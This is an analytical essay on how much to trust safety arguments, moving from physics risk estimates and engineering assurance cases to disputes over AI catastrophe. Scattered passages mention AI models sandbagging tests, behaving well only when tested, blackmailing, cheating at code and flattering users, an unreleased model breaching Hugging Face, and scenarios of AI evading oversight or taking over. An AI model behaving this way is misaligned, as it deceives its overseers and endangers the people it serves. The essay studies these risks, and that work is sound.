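Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because some go unnoticed.

Simple calculations go wrong too. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but still consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. A standard search routine in the programming language Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical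 results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

These figures measure different things, and a rounding error rarely changes a conclusion. We can't use them to estimate how likely a particular safety report is to be wrong, but they make it hard to believe that the chance is anywhere near one in a billion. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, or 1.5 million times the yearly risk they were trying to establish.

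Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers need a theory of gravity. They also need a model, which specifies where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other bodies to include. Then they have to do the calculation. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough:

chance that the argument is sound = chance that the theory is adequate × chance that the model is adequate, given the theory × chance that the calculation is correct

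If these chances are 99.99, 99.9 and 99.9 percent, the argument has about a 0.21 percent chance of being flawed. The division is useful because different checks find different flaws. A second team that repeats the calculation can catch arithmetic errors, but if it uses the same model, it will repeat its mistakes. A mistaken theory is even harder to notice. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it.

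### Fifteen megatons

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, with a best guess of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15 megatons.

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would not react. In the explosion, neutrons turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium as well, so the bomb had far more tritium to fuse than the designers had allowed for. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the area of the fallout at 7,000 square miles. The fallout irradiated islanders, American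 servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model, because physicists understood the theory but the designers had left out an important reaction. The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but not for the one they had assumed would contribute nothing. Other safety margins have the same weakness. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could set fire to the air exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, which protected them against a wrong rate for that reaction but not against a missing reaction. The Spectre attacks similarly exploited processor timing that security proofs had left out.

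The Bravo designers were experts working on a dangerous experiment, so expertise and high stakes are not enough to prevent such mistakes, though one famous failure can't show how often they happen.

### The risk if the argument is flawed

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues count the safety argument for RHIC as flawed because it overlooked that only survivors can check the record. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and corrected for it. Their correction didn't reveal a greater danger, as their limit on the risk was 2,000 times lower than Dar and colleagues' limit. The correction then drew an objection.

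We therefore need a separate estimate of how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. One way to start is to ask how likely it would seem if nobody had offered an argument for safety. If someone makes a mistake in an argument that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world, dropping pencils is still safe. A mistake in an argument that an engineered virus can't spread would be much more worrying, because viruses are known to spread.

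The probability of a flaw and the risk given a flaw also have to use the same definition of a flaw. If every rounding error counts, flaws are common but mostly harmless, so the average risk given a flaw is low, whereas if only errors that destroy the argument count, flaws are rarer but the risk given one is higher. Combining the 11 percent error rate in journal statistics with the risk that remains after an entire safety argument fails would be a mistake because it mixes these definitions.

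Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the LHC would have to be if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without an argument, so they concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

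A physicist might reply that 0.15 percent is absurdly high, because even if every argument about black holes failed, there would be no particular reason to expect a dangerous one. That may well be right, but it is another argument about physics, and Ord and colleagues were asking for someone to make that argument and defend a number. This is harder under a stricter limit, such as Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ per year. An argument with a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed would then be good enough only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻¹¹ per year.

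Some critics objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, that anyone could block any project by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection only if those claims have some support.

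Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that the analysts' estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that the correct estimate is one in a million still raises the overall probability of catastrophe to about one in 10 million.

### What does a second argument add?

Analysts can guard against a flaw in one argument by adding another that works differently. Giddings and Mangano did this for black holes with evidence from white dwarfs, which would still hold if the theory of evaporation were wrong. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent. But if whatever undermines one also undermines the other, the chance is still 10 percent.

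Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), using a program that should fail less than once in 1,000 uses. One argument, or "leg", is a proof that the program meets its specification. The other is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, in which an oracle (a person or another program) decides whether each output is correct. The proof may be worthless if the specification is wrong, and the tests may be worthless if the oracle is wrong. The specification and the oracle could both be wrong for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the program was supposed to do.

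In one example, the specification has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests make up for the bad specification, and the chance that the program misses its target after a successful proof and clean tests is 0.022 percent. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the chance is 9.8 percent, more than 400 times as high. In a less extreme example, either argument alone leaves a 12 percent doubt, and together they leave 4.5 percent. This is a large improvement, but multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 percent.

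Adding a second argument can even reduce confidence. In another example, an assessor starts out 80 percent sure that the program meets its target. Successful tests alone would raise this to 99.96 percent and a successful proof alone to 96.6 percent, but both together raise it to only 96.7 percent. The assessor thinks that even after clean tests, a program has only about a 1 percent chance of passing a check against a correct specification, and the model assumes that every program passes a check against a wrong one. A successful proof therefore raises the assessor's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. If the specification is wrong, the test oracle probably is too, so the assessor also loses confidence in the tests. Littlewood and Wright found these numbers with a computer search and don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs.

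A second argument can help AI safety cases in the same way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that many defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument alone but matter less in its fuller safety case, which relies heavily on control. The benefit depends on what the arguments share. If developers use the model's test performance to judge both its abilities and the strength of their safeguards, a model that deliberately does badly could mislead them about both.

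Arguments can also strengthen each other. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain how aircraft get approved even though nobody can test them for a billion hours. Suppose the way engineers designed and checked the software makes assessors 95 percent confident that it has no critical faults. After a period of testing without failures, they can then expect about ten times as long without failures in operation. To start, they need enough confidence only for the first few aircraft over the first few months, and about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for that. Experience with those aircraft then supports the next stage. But if the argument behind the 95 percent is wrong, the later calculations are wrong too.

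### Doubts that remain

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a stricter way of writing and checking safety cases. They want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that people have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require certainty.

In Assurance 2.0, each claim must follow logically from the claims below it. Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps in which the evidence strongly suggests the conclusion without guaranteeing it, because such a step is either a mistake or has a piece missing. They often put the missing piece in a "side-claim". In the chemical plant's safety case, for example, the assumption that the engineers found every dangerous combination of commands would become a side-claim. The engineers might support it by showing that they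 carefully followed a recognized method for finding hazards. The step that relies on this side-claim is then logically valid, but only because the doubt has moved into the side-claim.

Assessors then look for defeaters. They can refute a defeater, or change the system or the argument to deal with it. They may accept a leftover doubt, called a residual doubt, only after showing that its risk is negligible. For instance, if an automatic code checker gives some minor warnings, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, would have assessors consider how many warnings there are, how likely the faults behind them are to cause trouble, and how severe the trouble would be.

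The risk from a doubt about a safety argument is hard to estimate when the doubt concerns something nobody has thought of. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to Goemans and colleagues' argument about cyberattacks. Suppose the developer relies on monitoring instead of tests for unknown kinds of attack, and assessors doubt that it would notice a new one in time. To accept the argument despite that doubt, they would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack they can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience and arguing that it would be enough to cope with surprises. That argument would set a kind of bound on harm, and it would need its own evidence.

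Outside reviewers can find wrong assumptions that developers miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a scheming AI would need exceptional stealth to do so.

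The reviewers found two accidents that cast doubt on this, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers used for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses were well above it, so that accident is a sufficient counterexample by itself.

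### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of a safety case. Their example was the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument for this claim has seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent, the developer would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each to be 95 percent confident in the claim. A complete safety case has many more parts, so reaching 95 percent overall would require even more confidence in each.

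Even 95 percent confidence may be far too low. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident in an argument that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in 10 million, and that the risk is one in 1,000 if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues' formula then gives a risk of one in 20,000 from the possibility of failure alone, 500 times the one-in-10-million limit. To reduce that contribution to one in 10 million, the developer would need 99.99 percent confidence in the whole argument. If the argument had seven independent parts, this would mean about 99.9986 percent confidence in each.

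Nobody has a reliable way to measure confidence that precisely. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as a panel of experts. The panel gave a 71 percent chance that cyber risks would outpace a developer's monitoring, and its answers varied little over ten runs. That makes the method repeatable, but not necessarily accurate, because the models could make the same mistake every time.

Multiplying the confidence in each part also penalizes careful developers, because writing down an assumption that was already there adds another uncertain part and lowers the argument's score. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use. Their newer method accounts for how the parts are related, so two different arguments for the same claim can increase confidence in it. They use the numbers only after checking the logic and looking for defeaters. In *Assessing Confidence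 with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they had already argued that no single measurement can express how much confidence a safety case deserves.

Avoiding numbers also causes problems. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to their decision to go ahead. But precise numbers can hide serious doubts. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers worried that its rubber seals would fail in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

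*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence scores to make an argument look more rigorous than it is. It recommends recording each defeater, its severity and the assumptions made in judging it. Anyone who dismisses a defeater should also record why, so that reviewers can check the reason.

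## Who has to prove what in the dispute over AI catastrophe?

British regulators presume a nuclear plant is unsafe until its operator convinces them otherwise, so everyone knows who has to make the argument. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe have no such rule. Some think anyone who predicts the end of the world must prove it, while others think anyone who builds a machine more capable than people must first show it is safe. They also calculate the risk in different ways, and the method they choose can largely determine the answer.

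### Six even chances

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a many-condition model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a many-route model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

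Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a many-condition model, in which catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold. Nate Soares of MIRI uses a many-route model. He thinks a long list of things has to go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem in time to solve it, and the organization that builds the AI system has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. In 2022, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent.

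Suppose there are six things that could go badly, each with a 50 percent chance, and that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe depends on how many of them it takes:

- if all six have to go badly: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent
- if one is enough: 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98.4 percent

Someone who splits the same problem into ten even chances would get 0.1 percent or 99.9 percent without learning anything new. But if all six depend on one thing, such as how competent governments and companies are, they go well or badly together, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent in both models.

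Soares accepts that his requirements are linked in this way. He says listing more of them can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His estimate therefore depends more on his low opinion of that competence than on the length of his list. He supports that opinion by citing the American government's response to COVID-19.

The two models can also be combined, because there may be many routes to catastrophe and each may have several conditions. Carlsmith's report focuses on AI systems that seek power, so its six conditions describe one route, and a correct estimate for that route would be a minimum for the total. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual,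 an AI system or nobody. They point out that humanity survives only if people prevent all five, which is true by definition and so doesn't show how likely any of them is.

### The case for making pessimists prove it

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an online discussion that whoever proposes a way for the world to end has the burden of proof. His opponent thought AI might be more dangerous than anything before it, even if it tried to do what its operators wanted. Ngo thought such a bold claim needed correspondingly thorough support. His rule makes sense because people can easily invent more doomsday scenarios than anyone could refute. The RAND researchers who looked for an extinction scenario started from a similar presumption.

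The opponent replied that people's power to harm themselves has grown with their technology, as the world wars and nuclear weapons show, so expecting more danger from superhuman AI only extends the trend. The opponent also imagined someone before the nuclear age who worried only that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and so thought a bomb was safe if it couldn't do that. The physicists' argument about burning nitrogen ruled out that scenario but not nuclear war.

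Ngo and Soares also drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. Ngo became a little more optimistic because democracies managed to lock down and essential services kept running. People who disagree this much about how well society handles a crisis will probably also disagree about AI, even if they agree on who has the burden of proof.

A fuller case against the pessimists comes from the founders of the AI company Mechanize. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book claims that AI systems trained with methods like today's would develop alien preferences and, once they were powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues make four main objections:

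- **The theory makes no predictions that anyone can test.** They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory to predict something about today's systems that could turn out to be false. Herley made a similar complaint about claims that a computer is insecure.
- **The evidence doesn't fit.** The book's online appendix lists cases of AI models that blackmailed people, cheated at programming or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien.
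- **Training isn't like evolution.** The book compares the two because evolution gave people unpredictable tastes, such as a liking for ice cream. But evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like upbringing, which shapes people's values fairly predictably.
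- **Developers will get more than one try.** Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't take over the world. AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage, during which people can find problems and fix them.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that a friendly AI system might be hiding its real aims. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

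The comparison with cookies is weaker than it looks, because we trust the colleague on the strength of experience. People have shared food countless times, and very few were poisoners. We have no comparable experience of AI systems that could take over if they wanted to, and a model that recognizes tests can behave well in them for the wrong reasons. It also isn't reassuring that the bad behaviour is humanlike. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

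The objection that people will have more than one try is stronger, and OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is consistent with it. A gradual increase in power guarantees intermediate stages, but people may not learn enough from the failures during them.

Even if all four objections succeed, they show only that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved that catastrophe is nearly certain. The chance could be 30 percent, 3 percent, or one in a billion.

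### The case for making developers prove it

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replies to people who see nothing to worry about. He says that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI system behave as its developers intend, and that his opponents can't offer a satisfactory way to control even current systems. Because the harm could include human extinction, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is no danger.

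The lack of a safety method doesn't by itself show that something is dangerous, since nobody has a safety method for dropping pencils either. So Bengio also needs a positive reason to worry, and he gives several. One is that developers can't write down everything an AI system must not do, so they give it a goal and an incomplete set of rules. If the goal is hard to reach within the rules, a capable system may look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. Governments keep closing tax loopholes as companies find them, but people might not get many chances to fix the rules for a superintelligence.

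Ngo's rule is mainly about what to believe and Bengio's is mainly about what to do, so both can be right. Someone can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, just as a regulator can expect a reactor to be safe and still refuse to license it without a safety case. The disagreement is then about how strong a reason for worry must be before developers have to answer it.

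### Four ways to survive

Philosophers have tried to put the burden on optimists by asking them to explain how humanity survives. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper published in 2025, start from an argument with two premises. One says that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the other says that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, and a difficulty with each:

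- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. The difficulty is that AI has been improving quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind it.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. The difficulty is that every country and company gains by continuing while the others stop.
- **Alignment:** AI systems become extremely powerful, but their goals keep them from destroying us. The difficulty is that they may compete with us for resources or resist our attempts to control them.
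- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity. The difficulty is that each safeguard, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, sometimes fails.

To calculate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each of the four fails, assuming that the ones before it have already failed. They work through several imaginary people's estimates:

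| Who is estimating | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

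The strong optimist rates each way of surviving as nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, but their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties make the strong optimist's position unreasonable. To keep the chance of destruction below 5 percent, someone who is 80 percent sure that one of the plateaus will save us must also be more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed.

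The result also depends on what counts as destruction and on the period considered. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, and they consider a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the total chance would be about 10 percent over a century but 86 percent over 2,000 years. Their doubts about oversight are therefore much less serious for someone concerned only with this century.

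The paper is meant to challenge optimists, but it uses a many-condition model, in which destruction requires four separate failures. Each further way of surviving would lower the estimated chance of destruction. A fifth way with a 20 percent chance of working would reduce the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25 to 5 percent.

### Missed stories

Leonard Dung bases his objection on this point. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues neglect a future with many superhuman AI systems, in which no single one can take over because the others would stop it. This resembles our situation, since no individual human is powerful enough to destroy humanity, and large groups would find it hard to cooperate to do so. People might survive even if they had no control over these AI systems.

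Adding a category for "all other ways to survive" would make a list of survival stories logically complete, but Dung says nobody can estimate the probability of a category without knowing what might be in it. Estimates based on survival stories therefore tend to overstate the probability of destruction, and those based on destruction stories tend to understate it. He recommends using both, with the survival stories giving an upper bound and the destruction stories a lower bound. If the lower bound were 10 percent and the upper bound 6 percent, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

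This is a good check, but the bounds are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. If someone gives alignment a 90 percent chance of working when the true chance is 10 percent, the supposed upper bound could be far too low, no matter how many survival stories are missing.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the danger, and are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. But they doubt they have overestimated the danger by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons she might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. There could be other reasons, but it would be strange if one of those kept her away.

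Missing a party is a poor comparison, because we know from long experience why people miss parties. Nobody has ever watched a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Even experienced mechanics, when shown a diagram of reasons a car might not start, gave too little weight to the causes it left out.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) makes a different objection, that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that conflict with powerful AI systems would be destructive. Countries also have conflicting goals but don't always destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because each can hurt the other, while people may be unable to hurt an AI system far more powerful than they are.

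### Gradual harm

Kate Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau might not prevent a catastrophe. She draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as someone starting a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up until some event sets off a collapse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so few banks failed and there was little warning until the whole system was fragile. AI systems that never become superintelligent could weaken governments, markets and armies in a similar way.

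Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, those systems would by definition have been powerful enough to do it, so there would have been no technical plateau. This keeps the four categories complete but makes a plateau less likely, because it now also has to rule out slow damage by weaker systems. Anyone who thought a plateau was likely because AI might never become superintelligent has to lower that estimate.

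Vredenburgh also points out that the definition of destruction leaves out a future in which people survive but are permanently miserable. Cappelen and colleagues admit the omission but doubt such a future is likely, because an AI system that took nearly all of people's resources would have the same reason to take the rest.

Gradual risk also makes it harder to decide what developers have to prove. Suppose that 1,000 new AI systems each add a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. A cautious regulator might approve each one because its risk is small, but the total risk would be about 10 percent. Cappelen and colleagues suggest also counting a system's effect on later decisions, because AI becomes harder to stop as society depends on it more. That makes sense in principle, but a developer would then have to argue about systems that nobody has designed yet.

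### Could limits on intelligence prevent a catastrophe?

Optimists also have general arguments, one of which is that no machine can be intelligent enough to threaten humanity. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing, so a "superintelligence" might make no more sense than a "super-athlete" who is the best at every sport. Narayanan and Kapoor, who study AI and its effects on society, make a related point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to a summary of the essay, they think people owe their power to tools rather than raw intelligence.

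A limit on intelligence, if there is one, would rule out scenarios in which an AI system defeats humanity simply by being much cleverer. But to rule out every scenario, the limit would have to be below the level needed for a catastrophe, and human intelligence was enough to build nuclear weapons. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems no cleverer than people run much of the economy and many weapons. Those systems would have plenty of tools. Bengio adds that AI only needs to match the best AI researchers, because developers could then run hundreds of thousands of copies to speed up further research.

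Some limits on computation are certain, but they don't help show that a catastrophe can't happen. For instance, no AI system can solve the halting problem, but it doesn't need to solve it to design a virus.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on how slowly society adopts new technology. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between an improvement in AI and its effects, good or bad. He expects AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades. In *At a glance*, he and Kapoor summarize their argument in another essay that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

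Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and respond in scenarios where AI does harm only after many organizations have come to depend on it, such as a gradual loss of control over the economy. It doesn't stop attackers, who can adopt AI early even if institutions such as hospitals are slow to buy it. It also doesn't prevent accidents inside AI companies. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased, so slow adoption by customers couldn't have prevented the breach.

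Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. About half the probability lies on the worse side of a median, so their prediction could be exactly right and still leave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. They would probably object to that number, because they think no one has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, whereas insurers have records of past accidents. But without a sound basis for an estimate, no one can say the risk is small either.

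In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about its speed and scale. The argument that adoption will be slow is about speed. Slow adoption may delay a danger without removing it, though a delay is valuable if people use it to prepare.

Resilience, the approach Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for catastrophic risks, covers far more scenarios. A country that can quickly detect a new disease and make a vaccine will lose fewer people whether the virus came from nature, a terrorist or an AI system. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the kinds of measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, including protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and legal capacity for defence, and taking steps that would help however AI develops.

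To turn resilience into a general safety argument, someone would have to show that society could absorb the largest shock AI might cause, and nobody has. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, calls biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk. To show that society could absorb such an attack, people would need to know how deadly an engineered disease could be and how quickly they could stop it.

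People also have to build the defences. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but expected AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields and wanted governments to restrict what companies can release. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes the drawbacks of such restrictions and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. But they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Their proposals are a plan for making society safer, so they can't yet support the claim that it is safe.

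### An AI system that always obeys

Many of these arguments concern an AI system that turns against people. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that concentrating on this question has misled both sides. He starts with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A sceptic could raise several objections, and Nielsen answers them one at a time:

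| Objection | Nielsen's answer |
|---|---|
| Developers will train AI systems to refuse | Others will build systems that don't refuse, or remove the training |
| Such a virus may be impossible | Known viruses have each of these features, and researchers are getting better at combining them |
| The cultist could find the information online | A superintelligence would combine and apply it like a team of brilliant scientists |
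| Nobody really wants to end the world | The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas and tried to bring about the apocalypse |
| Governments will control laboratory equipment and watch for plots | This is the best objection, but institutions may not keep up if technology improves suddenly |

Nielsen doesn't expect this scenario to convince anyone. He uses it to ask more generally whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easy-to-make technology that could kill more than 90 percent of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist. Nielsen's other candidates include mirror bacteria, which are made of mirror images of normal molecules and might get past immune systems, and a nuclear bomb simple enough for amateurs to build.

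A proof that an AI system will always do what its user wants would rule out every scenario in which the system rebels, including those nobody has imagined. But if the system had a billion users and one in 100 million wanted to end the world, it would help ten people try. Developers could make it refuse them, but then they would need a proof about refusals, and that proof would cover only their own system. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be much more helpful with making pandemic viruses.

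Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power that AI provides, whether people or machines use it, so he denies that he is simply worried about misuse instead of rogue AI. He also argues that work on alignment may increase the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and speeds up their development. This second claim is harder to judge, since the same work might also prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen first.

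His argument doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. As he acknowledges, nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and there may not be one. If one exists, people could also discover it without AI, though probably much later. But to rule out catastrophe, a sceptic needs an argument that no such technology exists, that nobody who wants to use it can get it, or that defences will always work in time, and showing that AI systems won't rebel doesn't establish any of these.

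Nielsen suggests that no amateur has built a nuclear bomb because the nuclear material is so hard to get, which is at least a partial answer to that scenario. Keeping the material scarce protects against terrorists and rogue AI systems alike, however good their bomb design is. Nobody has found an ingredient for an engineered virus that is as necessary and as easy to guard.
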